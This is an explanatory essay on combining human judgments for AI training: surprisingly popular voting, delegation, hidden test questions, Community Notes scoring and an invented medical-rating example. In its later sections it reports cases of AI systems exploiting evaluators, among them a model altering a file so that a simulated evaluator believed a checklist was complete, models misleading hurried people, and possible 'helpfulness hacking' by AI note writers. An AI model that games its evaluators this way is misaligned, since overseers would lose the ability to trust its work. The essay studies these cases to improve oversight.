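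The researchers asked 720 online workers to rank sets of four countries by population, films by earnings or paintings by price. On average, the votes and the predictions were each about as accurate as random guesses. Combining them gave much better results. When people gave full rankings for both, the method beat six standard voting rules given three times as many votes. Asking for a more detailed prediction helped more than asking for a more detailed vote. The researchers chose the two conversion numbers using questions with known answers, so this version does need some ground truth.

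Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, extended the method to lists of 36 items by showing each of 432 participants only five at a time. Correcting each short ranking before merging them worked better than merging the votes first. Having participants pick just two of the five items, and predict the two that other people would pick, worked about as well as having them rank all five. Both versions generally beat standard voting rules, with an especially large advantage for paintings, where few people have the relevant knowledge.

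The researchers built each set of five from items six places apart in the true ranking. A company that didn't know the ranking couldn't space items this way, and sets containing nearly equal items would be harder to rank. The researchers' theoretical guarantee also requires at least 1,950 responses per set for 95% confidence, but they collected 16 for each set and question format.

### Small groups

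Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers contain a dangerous error. Raters notice such an error 40% of the time, and wrongly report one in 5% of safe answers. In a very large group, a majority would call every answer safe. The surprisingly popular method would classify every answer correctly, because it labels an answer dangerous if more than 8.5% of raters do. The original theorem is about very large groups like this one, but AI developers often have only a few raters judge each answer.

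With five raters, a single report of danger is 20% of the votes, which is enough for the method to flag an answer. It catches 92% of dangerous answers but also flags 23% of safe ones, so it misjudges 21% of all answers. A majority vote of five catches only 32% of dangerous answers but misjudges just 7% of all answers. With 50 raters, each method is wrong about 9% of the time, the surprisingly popular method because of false alarms and the majority vote because of missed dangers. A developer might still prefer the false alarms if a trusted expert can check them.

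The gap between votes and predictions can also be narrow. In an example from Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), the journal version of the first ranking paper, the correct ranking gets 40% of the votes against a predicted 34%. In a group of 20, that is eight votes. Losing two of them would reverse the result, which would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

### Experts who are too few or misjudge the crowd

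If only 2% of people know the truth and nobody else guesses it, the correct answer's vote share can exceed its predicted share by at most two percentage points. A gap that small could easily disappear if people predict round numbers like 5%. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan estimate that fewer than 20% of their participants were experts, and their theory requires more experts when everyone else's rankings are less accurate.

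The method also depends on what experts think others believe. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that in most cases "the expert knows what the non-expert will think". Some experts, though, forget how little other people know. In the Philadelphia model, the wrong answer, "yes", would win if people who knew about Harrisburg predicted that less than 29% of votes would be "yes". It would also win if people who were wrong predicted less than 64%, so the method works best when the majority is unaware that anyone disagrees.

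The method can also select a minority's answer when the minority is wrong. Suppose 4% of people believe a false medical claim and predict that 20% will agree. Everyone else has barely heard of it and predicts 1%. The average prediction is 1.8%, and the method selects the claim because its actual support is higher. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that people know how common the belief would be if it were false. Real people often don't, and then the method can't distinguish an informed minority from a fringe group.

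### Coordinated false predictions

Anyone who wants an answer to win can help it by predicting that it will get few votes. In the Philadelphia model, "yes" would win without any votes changing if slightly more than a sixth of the group, all of them "yes" voters, predicted that nobody would agree with them. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, but the payment may not deter someone who cares strongly about the result.

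Using the median prediction instead of the average would raise the number of liars needed from a sixth of the group to a half. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021) build a voting system on this idea in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*. In their example, a university department is deciding whether to hire someone. Members can say they want to accept or reject the candidate whatever their colleagues have learned. The software counts a committed supporter's vote and records their prediction of support as zero, the lie that would most help the candidate. It records a prediction of 100% for committed opponents. Everyone else reports whether an interview made them more or less favourable, and predicts what share of members will report in favour. The candidate wins if the share in favour exceeds the median prediction.

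If neither group of committed members is a majority, no coalition can gain more than a tiny amount by lying, and that amount shrinks rapidly as the total membership grows. But everyone must know how many committed members each side has, and Schoenebeck and Tao prove that no guarantee this strong is possible without that knowledge. Members of a department may know roughly where their colleagues stand, but anonymous online raters won't know this about each other.

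### An inverse version for language models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapt the method to groups of language models. They calculate from many questions how often each model gives a particular answer when another model gives the same answer or a different one, and use these rates as predictions instead of asking the models to predict one another's answers. They assume that the order of the options is random.

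The paper proves that if models err independently and do no worse than guessing, the correct answer's expected lead is no larger under this version of the method than under majority vote. In the paper's example, two models are always right and two guess at random between two options. When both guessers are wrong, a majority vote ends in a tie, but the surprisingly popular method picks the wrong answer because the two reliable models always agree, which makes their agreement unsurprising.

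Their alternative, inverse surprising popularity, uses the prediction that each model would have made if it had given a different answer. It picks the correct answer every time in the example. With two options in random order, the original method amounts to weighting models by how often they disagree with the others, and the inverse method to weighting them by how often they agree.

With four models and two options, the inverse weights never let one model overrule three, so they only matter when the models split two against two, a tie that a majority vote would settle by chance. In a simulation with models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the inverse version was right 90.5% of the time, majority vote 85.1% and the original version 79.9%. Majority vote is almost exactly halfway between the other two, which is consistent with the inverse and original versions settling the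 same ties in opposite ways.

Ai and colleagues also propose optimal weights, which extend the log-odds formula to more than two options. They estimate unknown model accuracies either from how often pairs of models agree or by treating the inverse version's answers as correct and scoring each model against them. They tested four fairly strong models, including GPT-4o, on preferences between chatbot answers (UltraFeedback), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), and predictions of whether women in an Indian maternal health programme, ARMMAN, would listen to its next phone message.

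| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.3% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Inverse version | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Estimated optimal weights | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

The gains over majority vote are too large to be chance, but they are only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. On MMLU, the best single model beat every combination. The original method did better on UltraFeedback than the theory predicts. It beat majority vote there in 15 of 16 combinations of strong and weak models, compared with four on ARMMAN and none on MMLU.

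Optimal weights helped much more when some of the models were weak, with gains of up to 14 points on ARMMAN. But with one way of estimating the weights, accuracy was exactly 84.30% in all four combinations that included the model Phi-4 but not GPT-4o. Phi-4 probably had enough weight to control every decision, much as if the other models had delegated to it. This works well if the estimates identify the best model, but errors the models share can distort the estimates, as they can distort peer-prediction scores.

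Ai and colleagues attribute the original method's weakness to language models having fewer systematic biases than human crowds. This seems doubtful, because Hossain and colleagues found that strong models share many errors. A more basic explanation is that the calculated predictions don't depend on a question's content. They come from averages over thousands of questions, so they can't account for Philadelphia being a tempting wrong answer the way people can. Asking the models themselves to predict others' answers might work better.

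The new methods also do little to overcome shared errors. On 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option, majority vote was right 17% of the time, the inverse version 19% and optimal weights 25%.

### What raters need to know

Delegation works only if raters doubt their own answers and know someone who is more likely to be right. With the surprisingly popular method, people who are wrong about Philadelphia don't have to realise it or know who studied geography. They only have to report what they expect others to say. The group can then find an informed minority without anyone naming its members. That minority can differ from question to question, and nobody accumulates other people's votes.

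The method takes more work, though, because everyone has to answer the question and predict how others will answer, while delegation lets most people skip the question. It is also unsuitable for questions without a ground truth. If 40% of the public want a chatbot to discuss a political controversy and people expected only 30%, the difference is no reason to overrule the other 60%.

The method can also easily miss a single expert. Suppose one nurse among 20 raters knows that a common medical belief is wrong. The nurse's answer gets 5% of the votes, so it wins only if the average prediction for it is below 5%. If just two raters guess 50% because they have no idea what others think, the average is at least 5% and the nurse's answer can't win. If the other raters know about the nurse's training, they can delegate to the nurse and get the right answer.

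## Nominated raters in an AI training pipeline

No published study appears to have used delegation chains to combine people's judgments of AI. Conitzer and colleagues raised the possibility in 2024. *Solidago* (2022), a paper about the content-rating platform Tournesol, lists delegation and vouching between contributors as future work. The available evidence comes from practices that resemble parts of the idea.

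A developer could use nominations to choose raters, decide who gets hard items, weight the labels, and pick people to audit the labels. A bad nomination does the least harm when it is used to choose raters, because the nominee still has to pass a test.

### Choosing and testing raters

Companies often select raters who agree with others. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that OpenAI screened for raters with a high rate of agreement (76%) when training GPT-3. Anthropic chose people who wrote well, and its raters agreed less often (63%). Another team relied on a "super group" whose judgments closely matched experts' judgments. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar use of "super raters".

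Agreement with researchers is a sensible test when raters stand in for the designers. On questions of fact, it also favours people who share the researchers' mistakes. If the researchers are right on 85% of a set of yes-or-no questions, a rater who is always right will agree with them on 85%, while a rater with exactly the same misconceptions will agree on 100%.

Nominations could widen the search for raters, since a nurse on the panel may know other nurses whom an advertisement wouldn't reach. If everyone takes the same test, a poor nomination wastes only one test, and friends who nominate one another gain no weight by doing so.

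The test can consist of questions with known answers, hidden among ordinary work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a company that pays a bonus to raters who pass such a test. If raters' effort were fixed, a longer test would quickly remove most of the luck. But raters who are almost certain to pass can work less and still pass, so their effort falls towards the cutoff, where luck again affects who passes. They prove that the variance in who passes then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of test questions. At that rate, increasing the test from 25 to 100 questions cuts the variance by about 58%.

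Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred questions that have clear answers and look like ordinary items. To find them, they take the comparisons on which a reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the human label over 90% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain.

An experiment with 90 raters compared hidden test questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. With both types, raters who got every question right were more accurate on their other work than raters who missed at least one. The gap was larger for the hidden questions.

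Clear questions identify careless raters better than they identify raters who can settle hard cases. A reward model can also be confident and wrong, and the test would then penalise the raters who could have corrected it. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts filter the questions, which helps if the experts don't share the model's mistake.

### Sending hard items to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of routing at Google DeepMind. Their AI rater searched the web to check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that matched the most common one. When confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdict of human raters replaced the AI's.

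| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of people alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences that were hard for it. The researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on the same sentences, so the 89.3% figure may be slightly too high.

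In the last row, people saw the AI's search results and quotations from websites, but not its reasoning or verdict. When they saw its verdict along with its reasoning or confidence, they followed the verdict too readily and did worse on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, the average accuracy of unassisted individuals on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

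A developer could send the 280 hard sentences to nominated specialists instead of a general pool. Even if the specialists judged all of them correctly, overall accuracy would reach only about 93.5%, because the AI was confident but wrong on the other 6.5% of sentences and the specialists would not see those.

The AI rater would also be an obvious choice of delegate, since it is more accurate than most people. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that one capable AI agent could collect delegations from many users. If everyone in this experiment had delegated every sentence to the AI, accuracy would have been 87.7%, below the 89.3% the group reached when people judged the hard sentences.

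### Weighting raters by record and viewpoint

Community Notes, on the social network X, already weights ratings by raters' records. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. In the pilot, X showed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, whoever gave them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that this left the system open to partisan rating, so X switched to a method that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

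Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the main formula, which predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$:

$$r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how lenient the rater is. The product $f_u f_n$ measures how well the note fits the rater's viewpoint, which the software infers from past ratings. The note's helpfulness score is $i_n$. Under the basic rule, X publishes a note if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

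Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1, ten have a viewpoint of −1, everyone is equally lenient, and $\mu$ is 0.2. The 90 all call one note helpful and the ten all call it unhelpful. Counting "helpful" as 1 and "unhelpful" as 0, the formula gives $i_n+f_n=0.8$ and $i_n-f_n=-0.2$, so $i_n$ is 0.3. If 80% of each group calls another note helpful, its $i_n$ is 0.6. X would publish the second note and not the first, even though 90% of raters called the first helpful and 80% called the second helpful. The full algorithm has more steps, but scoring notes this way stops a large group from deciding alone.

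The system also checks raters' records. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a rater's score is $(s-10h)/t$, where $s$ is the number of early ratings that matched a note's final status, $t$ is the total number of early ratings on notes that reached a status, and $h$ is the number of abusive notes the rater called helpful. Only early ratings count towards $s$ and $t$, so people can't improve their score by agreeing with a known result. The final round of scoring excludes ratings from anyone who scores below 0.66. Someone with 30 matches out of 40 scores 0.75, but calling one abusive note helpful lowers that to 0.5.

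This is a form of peer scoring because it measures raters against the eventual consensus rather than the truth. X has also added a check for raters who seem to coordinate, which Social Media Today reports treats their ratings as if they all came from one person.

### How well Community Notes works

Published notes seem to be accurate and useful. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who are part of the team that runs the system, cite one study in which 97% of the notes examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, and another in which reposts dropped 46% after a note appeared.

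But X publishes few notes, and often publishes them late. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites data from 2021 to early 2025 showing that only 8.3% of notes reached "helpful" status, and that those took an average of 26 hours. In ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a case study of two hurricanes found visible notes on only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims. A developer can wait longer for a label than readers can wait for a correction, but the shortage of ratings would still be a problem.

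Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on simulated raters to see how often it made mistakes. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm held back only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When most raters rated only a few notes, as in practice, it held back more than 40% of the helpful ones, even when everyone was honest.

They then added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. If about 12% of all raters did this consistently, every helpful note went unpublished. The filter failed because it compares raters with the consensus, and there were enough dishonest raters to shift the consensus. These raters didn't coordinate, so X's check for coordination might not catch them.

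Influence can also become concentrated without delegation. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a small minority supplies a disproportionate share of ratings, and that its members are more politically polarised than other contributors. In simulations, changing the pool of raters changed which notes appeared. A developer who chose raters for how active they were could end up with a similarly unrepresentative group.

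### AI writers that learn from the raters

Since September 2025, AI systems have also written notes, while people still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% over the following year. One AI system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of all helpful notes in June 2026 while using only 22% of ratings.

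The Community Writer resembles a model in RLHF because its developers trained part of it on what people had found helpful. Another model predicts whether raters will approve of a draft, and the system discards drafts that seem likely to fail. It can also delete a proposed note after as few as three ratings if they suggest that the note won't succeed. Deleting notes this early saves people's time, but it gives the first few raters more influence.

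Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI writers could learn "helpfulness hacking", writing notes that persuade raters without being accurate. Miller and colleagues measure approval, speed and coverage, but not accuracy, so their results can't show whether this has happened. Requiring agreement across viewpoints protects against partisan notes, but not against false claims that both sides believe.

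Asking people for more detailed feedback has had mixed results. In February 2026, X began letting contributors suggest changes to notes drafted by AI. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that these suggestions made the notes more helpful. But only 1.8% of these notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people.

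The shared notes had a median of 5 raters, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones, so many of them may have had too few ratings. Most were about posts that had no other notes, and those posts may have been harder to correct. Their raters were more experienced and more polarised than other raters. Suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints led to smaller improvements, while those from very active raters led to larger ones.

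### How training magnifies a rater's errors

In a single vote, a mistaken rater with too much weight causes one wrong decision, but in training the model can learn to produce the same mistake. A rater with over half the weight on every item decides every label. The labels then contain all of that rater's errors, and training rewards the model for answers that exploit them.

Keeping the other raters' labels doesn't prevent this. Suppose a rater with 60% of the weight always prefers confident answers, and the others always prefer cautious ones. A weighted Bradley-Terry fit would score confident answers higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. Their labels narrow the gap, but the model still gets more reward for sounding confident.

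The effect can be large even if the rater is rarely wrong. Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain a flaw that the dominant rater mistakes for exceptional quality. If the developer generates $n$ answers and keeps the one this rater likes best, the chance of keeping a flawed one is $1-0.98^n$, which is 18% for ten answers and 64% for fifty. Training by trial and error can have a similar effect, because it makes highly rated answers more common.

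If nine raters had equal weight and unrelated blind spots of the same size, fewer than one answer in two million would fool five of them. Spreading the weight therefore makes errors much harder to exploit, unless the raters share a misconception. Delegating by topic could make errors easier to exploit, because the model would only have to learn one person's blind spots in medicine and another's in law.

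This is an argument from how training works, and researchers don't appear to have tested it by training the same model with concentrated and evenly spread weights. There is evidence for one part of it, that models learn to exploit evaluators' mistakes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, review several cases:

- In 2017, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that people watching a video thought it had grasped the ball.
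- In a 2024 experiment, a language model changed a file so that a simulated evaluator believed it had completed a checklist.
- In another 2024 study, models misled people with limited time or expertise into thinking that their answers and computer programs were better than they were.

None of these experiments varied how much weight each evaluator had. They show that training can exploit evaluators' errors, but not how much worse the problem gets when weight is concentrated on a few evaluators.

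### A disputed medical answer

An invented example shows how a developer might combine these methods. Someone has missed a dose of a medicine and asks a chatbot what to do. Answer A is to take it now, and answer B is to wait for the next scheduled dose. A is correct for many medicines, but two doses of this one close together are dangerous, so B is right. If all 30 raters vote, A wins 19 to 11 because most of them apply the usual rule.

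**Topic delegation** guards against a majority that doesn't know the subject. Raters can pass their medical votes only to people who have done well on hidden medical test questions. A programmer delegates to a colleague who once worked in a clinic, and the colleague delegates to a nurse. Of the 30 raters, 22 delegate and eight answer. The nurse holds 17 votes, a pharmacist holds five, and six others share the remaining eight. The nurse chooses B, which wins regardless of how the others vote.

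The label is correct, but the nurse now decides every medical label. If the nurse tends to trust answers that mention official guidelines, the model can learn to mention guidelines whether or not they support its advice.

**A weight cap** guards against this kind of dependence, and against someone who gains the nurse's position by other means. Suppose no rater may cast more than six of the 30 votes, and any extra votes go to their owners' second-choice raters. The nurse and the pharmacist now have six votes each, and the other six raters have three each. The nurse, the pharmacist and two of the others choose B, so B wins 18 to 12.

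If those two had chosen A, the cap would have replaced a correct label with a wrong one. The developer could therefore ask an outside clinician to review any item where the cap changes the result. This would catch cases where the nurse and the rest of the panel disagree, but not those where they make the same mistake.

**Random audits** guard against shared mistakes and against raters who stop judging carefully once they have collected enough votes. Clinicians who take no part in the delegation check a random sample of labels, including those everyone agreed on. The software also records who cast each vote, so if the nurse turns out to misjudge certain kinds of cases, the developer can find the affected labels and lower the nurse's weight.

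With 100 checks a month, the auditors will almost certainly find an error that affects 5% of labels. They have a 61% chance of missing one that affects 0.5%, and training could make that error common in the model's answers, so they should also check new answers from the trained model. If the error has spread to 20% of those, 100 checks will find about 20 examples.

Sometimes the clinicians will disagree with one another too. The developer can then leave the comparison out of the training data, so that the model isn't rewarded for giving the answer preferred by whoever holds more votes.
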